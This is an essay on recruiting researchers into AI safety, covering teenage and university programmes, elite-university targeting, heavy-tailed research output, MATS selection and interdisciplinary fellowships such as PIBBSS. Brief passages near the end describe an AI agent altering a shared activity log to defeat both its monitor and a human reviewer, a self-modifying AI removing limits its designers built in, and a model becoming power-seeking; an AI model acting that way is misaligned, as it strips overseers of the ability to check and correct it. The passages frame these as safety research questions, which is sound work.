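If the window has a 1% chance of closing each year, youth is a large advantage. At 10%, there is an even chance that it closes within seven years, and the student is worth barely more than the engineer and the pupil about half as much as either. Speakers at the 2026 retreat thought research might be automated in two or three years, which is closer to the 25% column, where recruiting pupils is almost pointless. If they are right, the money is better spent on people who can start now, and the Atlas staff applied the same reasoning to their own careers.

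Uncertainty favours younger recruits, though. Someone who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely should expect 18.7 useful years from the pupil, 21.8 from the student and 14.8 from the engineer, because most of the expected years come from the slow scenario. The pupil's lead over the engineer depends on whether a year of work in 2050 is worth as much as one in 2028. It is probably worth less, since the field should be much bigger by then and will have made its early decisions.

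The table also counts everyone's working years as equally good, which they may not be, and it leaves out whether people do their best research young. On these figures, recruiting university students makes sense under most views about timelines, but recruiting 15-year-olds makes sense only for people who think there is a fair chance of having decades left, and only if it is cheap. Atlas cost about 30 times as much per person as my rough estimate for the student groups, and its fellows were further from starting work.

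### Objections and replies

Critics worry about programmes that put pressure on children. An Atlas applicant had to analyse an essay on AI risk with $50,000 at stake, and a teenager in that position has good reason to adopt the selectors' concerns. A former fellow defended the exercise, saying that applicants had to build a thoughtful counterargument and that the money made them read more carefully. Someone who ran the programme said the staff had been discussing how to make disagreeable people feel welcome. Non-Trivial says it takes its participants' "intellectual autonomy" seriously, and it completed a safeguarding review in 2024.

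Teenagers also find these ideas without any recruiter. *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023) begins with Sonia Joseph, who at 14 discovered a Harry Potter fan fiction popular in the same community and read it four times in her teens. Closing the programmes would leave pupils like her to explore the subject alone, while a well-run programme at least has adults in charge. But a programme also adds money and status, and if the retreats leave some university students feeling isolated for days, some 15-year-olds probably feel worse.

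A related objection is that early recruitment narrows people's interests before they have had time to form. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped found Stanford's AI safety group, was concerned with animal welfare until he joined the university's effective altruism club. Students often change their minds, and he may simply have heard a good argument, but the groups also select for agreement. The first members of Harvard's group were all considering alignment careers, so it would not have included anyone who thought the problem overblown. The organiser from Southern California reported that much of that group still didn't believe AI posed an extinction risk this century. This suggests that members don't simply absorb what they read, but the organiser responded by planning more reading on the risk.

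The organisers' best answer is that they teach a technical subject. A student who comes to learn interpretability and leaves unconvinced that AI poses a risk of extinction has still learned some machine learning. Atlas offered sessions on poverty and climate change, and Non-Trivial lets fellows choose their own topics.

Recruiters are often only slightly older than the students they recruit. One Atlas fellow attended the first session of summer 2022 and taught at the last two. The president of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club is due to graduate in 2029, so he was probably in his first year when 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) described the club's first general meeting. The Harvard and MIT groups avoided this problem in 2022 by using PhD students and working researchers as discussion leaders, but few campuses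 have enough of them. The organiser from Southern California had nobody with that experience, and a Harvard or MIT organiser advised teaching machine-learning skills instead of running a research programme, since badly mentored projects might put students off the subject.

The Post's article described a movement with billionaire backers that recruited at elite universities, and reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing people into the field. Mukobi's published plan for the Stanford group was to "funnel" the most promising students towards the field while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had helped create a course on human extinction, said the online forums where students read and argued cut out the academic world. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, thought the subject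 drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, but that other funders had neglected the more speculative risks. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. About 100 students had completed his group's discussions.

The plan to avoid professors is the hardest part to defend. Academics who disagree are the people most likely to notice when a student group's reading list is one-sided, even though the group has good reasons to recruit students first. The Post also reported that a postdoctoral fellow would teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department, which would help. Edwards said it would be "a regular Stanford class", not taught by students or outside experts.

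## The case for and against concentrating on elite universities

Recruiting mostly at elite universities, as the Post described, can look like snobbery, but there is a reasonable argument for it. It has four premises:

1. Research output is heavy-tailed, which means that a small share of researchers produces a large share of the results.
2. Recruiters can recognise many of these people early, while they are still students.
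3. Selective universities have more of them per head than other universities do.
4. Recruiters have limited money and can't reach everyone.

If all four premises are true, recruiters with a small budget should spend it at a few selective universities. The argument can hold even if most good researchers went elsewhere. Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise, but the evidence for the other three varies a lot in quality.

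### What a heavy tail is

Height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its spread is measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Heights further from the average quickly become rarer. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, one in 32,000 is more than four, and one in 3.5 million is more than five.

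In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in a normal distribution. One example is the power law, or Paretian distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible value and α sets how heavy the tail is. Each doubling of *x* divides this chance by the same number. Another example is the log-normal, which tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together. Research may work like this, since a paper needs a good idea, a working experiment and a clear write-up, and a failure at any of these can ruin it.

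*How much does performance differ between people* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reviews the evidence on this question for people who recruit and hire in the effective altruism movement. Daniel and Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, ask the reader to imagine people walking into a room one at a time. Each new tallest person will usually be only slightly taller than the last, but the first billionaire may well arrive before anyone worth half a billion, and may own more than everyone else in the room combined.

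They suggest asking what share of the total belongs to the top 1%, rather than treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. The table gives some of their figures, several of which come from curves fitted to the data.

| Quantity | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, 1958–2008, among well-cited authors | 26% |
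| Career citations of scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers written by the same scientists | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

Scientists are barely more unequal than cooks when their output is measured in papers, but about twice as unequal when it is measured in citations. Start-ups are far more unequal still. The figures also depend on the group measured, and Daniel and Todd warn against comparing rows too directly, since well-cited *Nature* authors are already an elite.

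### How unequal research output is

The largest data set comes from O'Boyle and Aguinis's *The Best and the Rest* (2012). They objected that researchers in their field, management, assumed a bell curve and often dropped or adjusted outliers to make the data fit. They assembled 198 samples covering 633,263 people, of whom 490,185 were researchers in 54 fields and the rest were entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each researcher, they counted articles in the field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009, then checked whether a bell curve or a power law fitted the counts better.

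The power law fitted better than the normal curve in all 54 fields. In agriculture, the normal curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Authors averaged 1.91 articles, so these 460, fewer than 2% of the total, had at least 9.6% of the author credits.

This result is weaker than it looks. The sample contains only people with at least one article in a top journal, so nobody can score below one. A normal curve with the average and spread of the agriculture data would give 23% of authors fewer than zero articles. Almost any lopsided curve would fit better, so the test can't show that a power law is the right one. Daniel and Todd cite a 2009 reanalysis of 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. A power law fit clearly better than the other heavy-tailed curves in only one of them.

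Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that large departures from the normal curve often come from how people measure performance. They listed seven conditions that a measure should meet, such as reflecting behaviour, including the full range of performers, and comparing people in similar jobs. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they reported that measures that broke one or more of the conditions gave skewed results, while measures that came closer to meeting them fitted a normal curve better.

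The sample of researchers seems to break at least two of the conditions. It leaves out everyone who never published in a top journal, and it mixes different jobs. Urology is the largest of the 54 fields, with 37,761 authors, and a surgeon who co-wrote one article counts the same as a full-time scientist. Some of the inequality in the data therefore reflects differences in how much time people spent on research.

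But Beck and colleagues studied how well people do their jobs, whereas someone who funds AI safety research cares about results. Two researchers might be similar in skill and effort and still differ greatly in what they discover. A weaker version of the first premise therefore still holds. Research results are unequal, probably more so than output in ordinary jobs, but part of the inequality has nothing to do with the researcher. Nobody seems to have measured how results are distributed among AI safety researchers.

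### Spotting researchers early

Recruiting the top 1% depends on how well anyone can predict who they will be. The best evidence in Daniel and Todd's review is a 2016 paper in *Science* by Sinatra and colleagues, who studied 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model, a paper's citations equal *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is the scientist's constant ability and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. Luck mostly determines how many citations any one paper gets, but it largely averages out over a career. Estimates of *Q* from a scientist's first years of publishing predicted Nobel prizes better than the number of papers or total citations did.

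This supports the second premise for people with a publication record, which students don't have. The estimates use citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on someone's first six years isn't available until year 16. Even when based on 20 papers, the model's prediction of a standard citation score was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of productive scientists.

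The evidence on younger people comes mostly from test scores. In a 2018 study of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that is scored out of 42, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations. If that relationship holds across the range, a ten-point lead would correspond to about 55% more citations. Another study followed 1,586 people whose SAT mathematics scores at 13 put them in the top 1%. Those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication later, even after the researchers controlled for their highest degree.

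The olympiad study also weakens the case for choosing people by university. A gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten programme. The link between score and later success was almost as strong when the researchers compared contestants from the same year who earned their PhDs at the same university, so scores predicted a lot that the name of the university didn't. But olympiad mathematics is much closer to research in mathematics than to most AI safety work, and scores may predict less in a young field with few settled problems.

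Even a good predictor of research output may not give heavy-tailed predictions. Suppose a researcher's output is *Y* = *X* × *L*, where *X* is something a recruiter can measure and *L* is luck, independent of *X*. The expected output of someone with a given *X* is *X* times the average of *L*, so the distribution of predicted output has the same shape as the distribution of *X*. If *X* follows a bell curve, so do the predictions, however unequal actual output is. Lottery winnings are extremely unequal, for example, but the best forecast of each player's winnings is proportional to the number of tickets they hold.

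In Sinatra and colleagues' data, the top 1% of scientists by ability account for 3.1% of total ability, while the luckiest 1% of papers account for 8.7% of total luck. If ability were distributed like the upper half of a bell curve, the top 1% would account for 3.6%, so ability in this model is no more concentrated than that, even though its log-normal distribution is technically heavy-tailed. A commenter on the forum page for *How much does performance differ between people* made the general point that "heavy-tailed" distributions can have thinner tails than a bell curve in the range people care about.

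Daniel and Todd still guess that predicted performance in complex work is often heavy-tailed, though they say they base this more on general impressions than on the evidence they reviewed. The review left them a little less confident that very heavy tails are common. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) concludes that employers should invest heavily in advertising and selection where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, as in scientific research. This advice involves searching widely as well as choosing carefully, so it doesn't favour a short list of universities.

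### Two pools of students

An invented example shows how the third premise works. Suppose a group of selective universities has 5,000 students, and there are 500,000 other students. Research ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but the average at the selective universities is one standard deviation higher. Suppose also that only people at least 3.5 standard deviations above the general average will do outstanding research.

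The threshold for outstanding students is 2.5 standard deviations above the selective students' own average, and about 0.62% of them, or 31 people, are above it. About 0.023% of the other students are above it, or 116 people. Outstanding students are about 27 times as common in the selective pool, but that pool contains only 21% of them. Supporters of concentrating on elite universities can correctly cite the first figure, and critics the second.

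The density differs so much because bell curves fall away quickly. At ability *x*, measured in standard deviations above the general average, the selective pool is denser by a factor of e^(*x* − 0.5), so each extra standard deviation multiplies its advantage by about 2.7. The advantage is largest for the most able people, and it shrinks as a field grows and has to lower its bar.

The next table varies the bar and the size of the selective pool's head start.

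| Head start of selective pool | Bar | Above bar, selective | Above bar, other | Density ratio | Selective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 116 | 6 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 334 | 3,105 | 11 | 10% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 31 | 116 | 27 | 21% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 68 | 41% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 114 | 116 | 98 | 49% |

Selective universities are a minor source of talent if their students' advantage in research ability is half a standard deviation, but they supply half of the total if it is one and a half. Nobody has measured this advantage for AI safety research, so the argument depends heavily on a guess.

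The result also depends on how much ability varies within each group. If it varies a fifth less among students at selective universities than among the others, the number above the bar falls from 31 to about 4. This probably overstates the problem, because admissions offices turn away weak applicants rather than exceptional ones, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to the extremes.

If telling one student about AI safety costs $10 at any university, reaching every student at selective universities would cost $50,000, or about $1,600 per outstanding student. Reaching every student elsewhere would cost $5 million, or about $43,000 per outstanding student. A recruiter with only $50,000 would reach 31 outstanding students by spending it all at selective universities and about one by spending it elsewhere.

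A second $50,000 spent on the selective pool, however, would reach the same 31 people again, so a recruiter with more money should move on to the other pool as long as an outstanding student is worth at least $43,000. The argument for concentration is therefore about where to spend first, and it weakens as budgets grow. It also weakens if outreach is cheaper outside the elite campuses. The two pools cost the same per outstanding student if reaching each student in the other pool costs 37 cents. A mailing list or an online post can be that cheap, though it's a poor substitute for a weekly dinner with a discussion leader.

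A recruiter cannot observe ability directly. Suppose everyone takes a test that measures ability with some random error, and the recruiter keeps those who score 3.5 or higher. The next table shows the results for tests of different quality, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect test.

| Correlation of test with ability | Selective pool: pass, and truly above bar | Other pool: pass, and truly above bar | Density ratio among those who pass |
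|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, all of them | 116, all of them | 1 |
| 0.71 | 193, of whom 19 | 3,332, of whom 69 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 528, of whom 18 | 20,030, of whom 65 | 10 |
| No test | 5,000, of whom 31 | 500,000, of whom 116 | 27 |

A recruiter with a perfect test would have no reason to care where anyone studied, but the noisier the test, the more useful it is to know a candidate's university. If two students get the same score on a noisy test, the one from the more selective university is probably better, because the other's score is more likely to be a fluke. So even recruiters who don't care about prestige have a reason to give some weight to university.

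Daniel and Todd cite two large reviews of how well tests of general mental ability predict performance in ordinary jobs. The reviews used broadly the same data but corrected for its flaws differently, and reported correlations of 0.51 and 0.22. If tests of research ability predict performance about as well, the row for 0.5 is the optimistic one.

Even a poor test removes much of the selective pool's advantage. Suppose the test costs $1 per student and has a correlation of 0.71 with ability, and a closer assessment of each person who passes costs $1,000 and is always right. Finding each outstanding student then costs about $10,300 in the selective pool and $55,300 in the other, or about five times as much. If the recruiter had to assess everyone closely, the other pool would be 27 times as expensive.

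**How much the tail matters.** The example counts people just below the bar as contributing nothing. In a smoother version, output equals e^(*sA*), where *A* is ability and a larger *s* makes the tail heavier. The average selective student is then e^*s* times as productive as the average student elsewhere, and the top 1% of the general pool produce a share Φ(*s* − 2.33) of its output, where Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a normal distribution below *z*.

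If the top 1% produce 7.2% of the output, as with career citations, *s* is about 0.87 and the average selective student is worth 2.4 others. The ability part of Sinatra and colleagues' model alone gives the top 1% a 3.1% share, which lowers the ratio to 1.6. A selective student would be worth 24 others only if the top 1% produced 80% of the output, as they do among start-ups. An advantage of 27 to 1 therefore requires either an extremely heavy tail or a strict bar.

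Something like a strict bar does exist, because fellowships have few places. But even MATS, which accepts about one applicant in 20, is not looking for people 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, who are about one in 4,300. The realistic advantage per head is probably between 2 and 27, and closer to 2 for a field that wants thousands of fellows a year.

### Does prestige track ability?

In the example, the two pools differ in ability by assumption. In practice, recruiters infer ability from prestige, and academic hiring shows how concentrated prestige can be. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors who worked between 2011 and 2020 at 368 American universities that grant PhDs. Of those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities, and 13.8% had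 trained at Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison or Stanford.

These figures support concentrating on a few universities less strongly than they seem to, because the 20.4% amounts to about 79 universities. Even in a profession famous for caring about pedigree, a recruiter who had visited only the top five universities would have missed 86% of the future professors, and one who had visited the top eight would have missed about 80%.

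The study also can't show that the professors from prestigious universities were more able. Wapman and colleagues counted a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hired its graduates. In mathematics and computing, only 13% of professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one where they had trained. That would happen if the best students went to the most prestigious departments, but also if hiring committees simply trusted famous names.

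Differences in faculty size between universities don't account for the pattern. In 94 of 107 fields, the real hierarchy was steeper than those produced by shuffling the hiring at random while keeping each university's number of hires and placements the same. But this result is still compatible with either explanation.

Professors who trained at universities that produce few faculty were nearly twice as likely to leave their jobs in any given year. They might have been weaker researchers on average, or they might have had worse jobs, fewer resources and less help from well-connected supervisors. Wapman and colleagues cite earlier work in which prestigious affiliations improved a paper's chances when reviewers could see who had written it, and in which professors at prestigious universities had more resources and wrote more papers. If prestige helps people succeed, the success of elite graduates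 overstates their ability. Wapman and colleagues say that "pedigree is not destiny" and that their analysis doesn't identify causes.

*An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* (2026) identifies where 1,096 professors in 38 programmes earned their doctorates. About 22% of the universities trained 78% of the professors, which is close to the American pattern. Toronto trained the most, with 104, followed by Waterloo with 64, while MIT trained 29. Toronto and Waterloo are big public universities close to many of the jobs, so an 80/20 split can come from size and geography as well as from selecting the best students.

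An undergraduate university is a worse signal than the faculty data suggest, for two further reasons. Both studies record where professors earned their doctorates, while student groups mostly recruit undergraduates, who may later move to a more famous university. Admission to a selective university at 18 depends on schooling and family circumstances as well as on ability.

Prestige may matter more in policy work, even where it has little to do with ability. Daniel and Todd cite a British government study in which more than half of Cabinet members and more than two-thirds of senior judges had degrees from Oxford or Cambridge. Someone who wants contacts among future ministers has a good reason to go there. That reason depends on a guess about who will hold power, so it would be a poor one for choosing interpretability researchers.

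A programme that gives every applicant the same coding test could test the third premise directly by comparing pass rates by university. If 16% of applicants from selective universities passed and 2.3% of the others did, the gap between the groups would be one standard deviation, as in the example, assuming that both have the same spread. The result would apply only to applicants, who may be unusual for their universities, but it would be better than a guess. MATS could probably make the comparison with records it already holds.

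### Choosing target universities

The idea that a few people matter most influenced where the effective altruism movement recruited. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement's local groups, had a web page on its current thinking that included a section on talent being "high variance". In 2021, Daniel and Todd described the page as already deprecated. In the early 2020s, the Centre also gave extra support to groups at a short list of "focus universities". Many of the AI safety groups at these universities, including Harvard's, grew out of the effective altruism movement.

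Daniel and Todd reason that if recruiters can identify in advance the people who will have an especially large impact, they will probably want to target their outreach. But they list as a question for further research the cost-effectiveness of two ways of growing the movement: promoting it in the mass media and giving material to olympiad contestants. The case for targeting was therefore mostly theoretical, and it did not include the cost of reaching a student, which decides the answer in the two-pool example.

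Kairos now supports groups at a wider range of universities, and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative is trying to start groups at universities in the American top 100 that lack them. This is still selection by rank, but it is far less narrow. It also fits the two-pool argument, in which a recruiter moves to the second pool once the first has been covered. Harvard, MIT and Stanford have had groups for several years, so a new group at the university ranked 60th would probably reach more people who have never heard of AI safety than a second group at Harvard.

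Remote programmes such as BlueDot's course and SPAR go further, since they don't depend on a campus. They resemble the version of the example in which the recruiter screens a large pool with a test that is easy to run, then looks closely at those who do well. MATS also admits some people without a degree, which would make little sense if university were a reliable guide to talent.

Open applications don't guarantee an even spread of applicants, because people have to hear about a programme before they can apply. Suppose that half of the 31 outstanding students in the selective pool hear about an online course from friends or a campus group, but only a tenth of the other 116 do. If everyone who hears about it applies, the course gets about 16 outstanding applicants from the selective universities and 12 from everywhere else. Selective universities then supply 57% of the outstanding applicants,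 although they have only 21% of the outstanding students. Organisers looking at that cohort might conclude that the talent is at the selective universities and put more groups there, which would make the imbalance worse. Asking applicants how they heard about the course, and comparing the answers by university, would help organisers to avoid this mistake.

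## Why mathematics, physics, computer science and philosophy dominate

The best figures available cover what people in AI safety work on, which is only a rough guide to what they studied. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the current MATS programme was 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% "agency", 10% governance and 9% security (the total is 102% because of rounding). Oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, and agency includes both mathematical theory about idealised agents and research on cooperation between AI systems. About 70% of the programme is in evaluations, interpretability, oversight and control, where people mostly write code and run experiments.

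Policy work makes up a smaller share of MATS than of the whole field. Kidd said governance's share of MATS had stayed roughly the same for two years, partly because GovAI, IAPS and others already ran governance fellowships. In McAleese's 2025 count, nearly half of the field's staff do non-technical work.

MATS says many of its fellows have a background in mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, but doesn't give numbers. ARENA reports that 12 of the 26 people who finished its course in June 2026 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and that the group's expertise included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA selects partly for skill in Python programming, which favours particle physicists who analyse data for a living over most historians.

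Computing dominates AI safety research, and mathematics and physics are common ways into it. Philosophers are probably few, and their influence comes mostly from the field's early years.

### From proofs to experiments

In the 2000s and early 2010s, no AI system resembled the ones that worried safety researchers, so there was nothing to experiment on. Researchers could only argue about such systems or prove theorems about simplified versions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and researchers there asked what a machine far more intelligent than people might do and whether its makers could control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied the mathematics of idealised agents, including how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. These questions suited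 philosophers and mathematicians, who went on to write much of what newcomers read.

Large language models changed AI safety research from about 2020, as graduate students became able to alter a model's training and measure the effect. AI companies expanded their safety teams, and Redwood Research and Anthropic started in 2021. These employers needed people who could train models and write reliable code.

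By early 2024, the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer the first two because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. MIRI has turned towards politics, and according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, it now thinks that there isn't time for much research and that governments need a global treaty.

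### How MATS scores applicants

Until 2026, each group of MATS mentors reviewed its own applicants. For cohort 10, in summer 2026, MATS scored everyone centrally, and about 600 of some 2,200 applicants went on to the mentors. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track, which covers the experimental areas:

score = 0.50 × *r* × *R* + 0.35 × (0.50 × *M* + 0.30 × *S* + 0.20 × *A*) + 0.15 × *P*

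*R* is research skills, *M* is machine-learning engineering, *S* is software engineering, *A* is mathematics and *P* is soft skills. A language model grades these against a written rubric. The multiplier *r* depends on how close the applicant's research experience is to the work of the mentors they applied to. It is 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. For someone with direct experience, the weights are as follows.

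| Component | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% |
| Soft skills | 15% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

Technical execution makes up 35% of the score, but the multiplier matters more for someone from another discipline. It can lower the score of an applicant with distant experience by up to 20 points out of 100, more than the weight of machine-learning engineering. Suppose a psychologist gets 9 out of 10 for research and soft skills, 3 for machine learning, 4 for software and 5 for mathematics, while a machine-learning student with direct experience gets 7 for everything. Without the multiplier, the psychologist would score 7.1 overall and the student 7.0. The multiplier lowers the psychologist's score to 5.3.

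The multiplier may still be fair, since someone who has run excellent surveys could need months to learn how to run experiments on a model. According to MATS, interpretability mentors tended to favour applicants with high scores in mathematics and relevant research, while control mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills. The analysis suggests that the formula gives machine-learning engineering too much weight compared with the mentors' rankings.

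The formula is too new to have caused the skew, though it may help preserve it. The causes start earlier, since the Harvard and MIT student groups advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes. Theory programmes also select for mathematical background. Iliad's *Announcing* advertises mathematical alignment programmes for 2026, and someone who asked on its page whether a physics degree and some courses with proofs would be enough was told yes.

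### What each discipline has contributed

Mathematicians can prove that a property of an agent holds in every case. A 2023 fellow at PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, proved that a weak form of "reflective stability" is equivalent to "dynamic consistency", according to a mentor quoted in Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective*. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to act. Roughly speaking, it is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change how it makes decisions. Odysseus is neither, because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens and has his crew tie him to the mast to stop himself. An AI system that could rewrite itself might have a similar reason to remove a limit its designers had built in. Another fellow, Cecilia Wood, studied whether self-modifying agents would keep designs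 that make them pursue their goals less aggressively.

Physics supplied interpretability with a method from computational mechanics, a theory of what an ideal observer has to keep track of to predict a process. PIBBSS lists among its outputs a 2024 paper in which Shai and colleagues applied the theory to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They trained a small transformer to predict symbols from an artificial source that moves between hidden states. An ideal observer can't see the current state but can keep a probability for each possible one. With three states, every set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the theory predicts which points the observer will visit. Shai and colleagues found the same pattern of points in the network's internal activity, even though training had rewarded it only for predicting the next symbol. The method gives researchers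 a prediction to test before they look inside a network. But the result is early, and nobody can write down the hidden states in advance for a large model trained on ordinary text.

Philosophers have mostly contributed arguments about what to worry about. Daniel Dennett pointed out that people often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, as when a chess player thinks that the computer wants to protect its queen. Two PIBBSS fellows, George Deane and Giles Howdle, considered an AI system that treats itself this way. Nora and Dusan report that the fellows explored the argument that such a system could learn to plan effectively by treating itself this way, and become power-seeking. Plausibly, this is because a system with a picture of its own goals can predict what it will do next month and arrange things now to help. Experiments are needed to find out whether any current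 model does this, and experimenters could start by looking for a model's representation of its own goals.

Computer science gives AI safety researchers methods beyond machine learning, such as automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 cohort describes how Agustín Martínez Suñé combined automated planning with language models, with the aim of giving AI agents measurable safety guarantees.

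### Which disciplines are scarce

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its systems while a second program flags suspicious actions for a human reviewer. It flags 200 actions a day, and perhaps one is dangerous. A machine-learning researcher would probably try to make the program more accurate. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, would test the reviewer as well. They might plant dangerous actions among the harmless ones and compare how many the reviewer catches in the first and last hours, or check whether a confident explanation from the agent makes the reviewer more likely to approve an action.

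A safety engineer would look at how the whole arrangement could fail. If the program and the reviewer each miss one dangerous action in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. But if both rely on the same activity log, an agent that can alter the log defeats both at once. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power routinely look for such shared weaknesses. A sociologist might ask whether the reviewer is thanked for stopping the agent or blamed for the delay, because a reviewer who expects blame will stop it less often.

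Lawyers would ask who pays when things go wrong. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, worked on this question as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023. He proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, together with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. In an invented example, a company worth $10 billion has an AI system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so under strict liability alone it expects to pay only $10 million. If the system also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first, punitive damages of about $5 billion for that accident would make up the difference.

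Some people in the field already study all of these questions, and the shortage is hard to measure without a count of degrees. The best evidence for it comes from organisers who have tried to recruit from other fields. Nora and Dusan wrote that they knew of no other programme that specifically gave such researchers a way into technical AI safety, though MATS does invite some of them. In its call for applications that closed in September 2026, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine-learning experience and policy professionals from areas such as biosecurity and nuclear policy.

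### PIBBSS and its results

The PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers, usually at PhD level or above, with AI safety mentors for about three months. PIBBSS originally stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship has kept the old name. It took 20 fellows in 2022, its first year. The organisers said then that they were sceptical of interdisciplinary work done for its own sake and wanted a specific reason to think that a field could help.

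According to PIBBSS, the fellowship had more than 73 alumni by mid-2026. That is about a sixth as many as MATS had that January. Its first winter cohort, of about 20 people, starts in Cape Town in November 2026. Good Ventures is the field's largest funder, and its *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants, totaling $1,686,290, for a summer fellowship for academics.

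The results are encouraging but hard to judge. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher in the 2024 cohort, studied sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to split a model's internal activity into many separate "features". He found that features do not occur independently, though it is convenient to assume they do, and that a few combinations occur together far more often than the rest. According to PIBBSS, six of eight mentors that year rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. However, mentors chose and supervised these projects, and there is no comparison with what they would have achieved with machine-learning students.

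Some methods don't transfer well. One fellow in 2023 learned that techniques from computational neuroscience can't be applied directly to AI models and that some may be useless. Nora and Dusan said that most of the fellowship's 18 fellows that year studied natural rather than social systems because the programme had gained more traction in fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory. The programme was designed to widen the field, but it has drifted towards machine learning. In 2024, eight of its 12 listed projects were about language models or how neural networks learn, and none was about law. The organisers wanted a better balance the following year.

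### Are the bottlenecks technical?

More than 55% of respondents to AE Studio's 2024 survey at least somewhat agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. Berg and colleagues report that respondents expected other researchers to be lukewarm about the idea. The sample was recruited almost entirely through LessWrong, but if the pattern holds more widely, a team leader might pass over a psychologist because they wrongly expect colleagues to object.

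The question was easy to agree with, though, because respondents didn't have to weigh trade-offs, such as whether to hire a sociologist or another interpretability researcher. Their enthusiasm for evaluations and interpretability suggests they would pick the interpretability researcher, but the survey's list of research directions came from a review of existing work, so it couldn't capture much interest in anything new.

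The case for a mostly technical field rests on what employers and senior researchers want. MATS reported in 2024, after 31 interviews, that safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted "iterators", experimental researchers who advance existing lines of work. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for "amplifiers", who manage and support other researchers. Kidd argued in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that if a serious accident led governments to regulate AI, companies would need safety methods that were ready to use, and would be more likely to adopt cheaper ones. Demonstrations of models misbehaving also give lawmakers something concrete to act on.

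A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and leaders helps MATS choose mentors, and it has usually rated governance researchers fairly low. Kidd thinks good governance research is harder to do, partly because it is less obvious what anyone should do with the results. The committee includes many governance researchers, so technical people favouring their own subject can't fully explain the low ratings. But Kidd accepts that the committee may be biased, and MATS sets minimum numbers for some areas to keep its research varied.

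Employers' answers are better evidence of whom they want to hire next than of which disciplines are missing. A company that has never employed a safety engineer may not know what one would do, and MATS says its newer interviews, from late 2025, were mostly about technical safety. Solving a technical bottleneck may also require skills from outside machine learning. If reviewers approve dangerous actions because they are tired, the control method has failed, and researchers who run experiments on humans are best placed to find out why.

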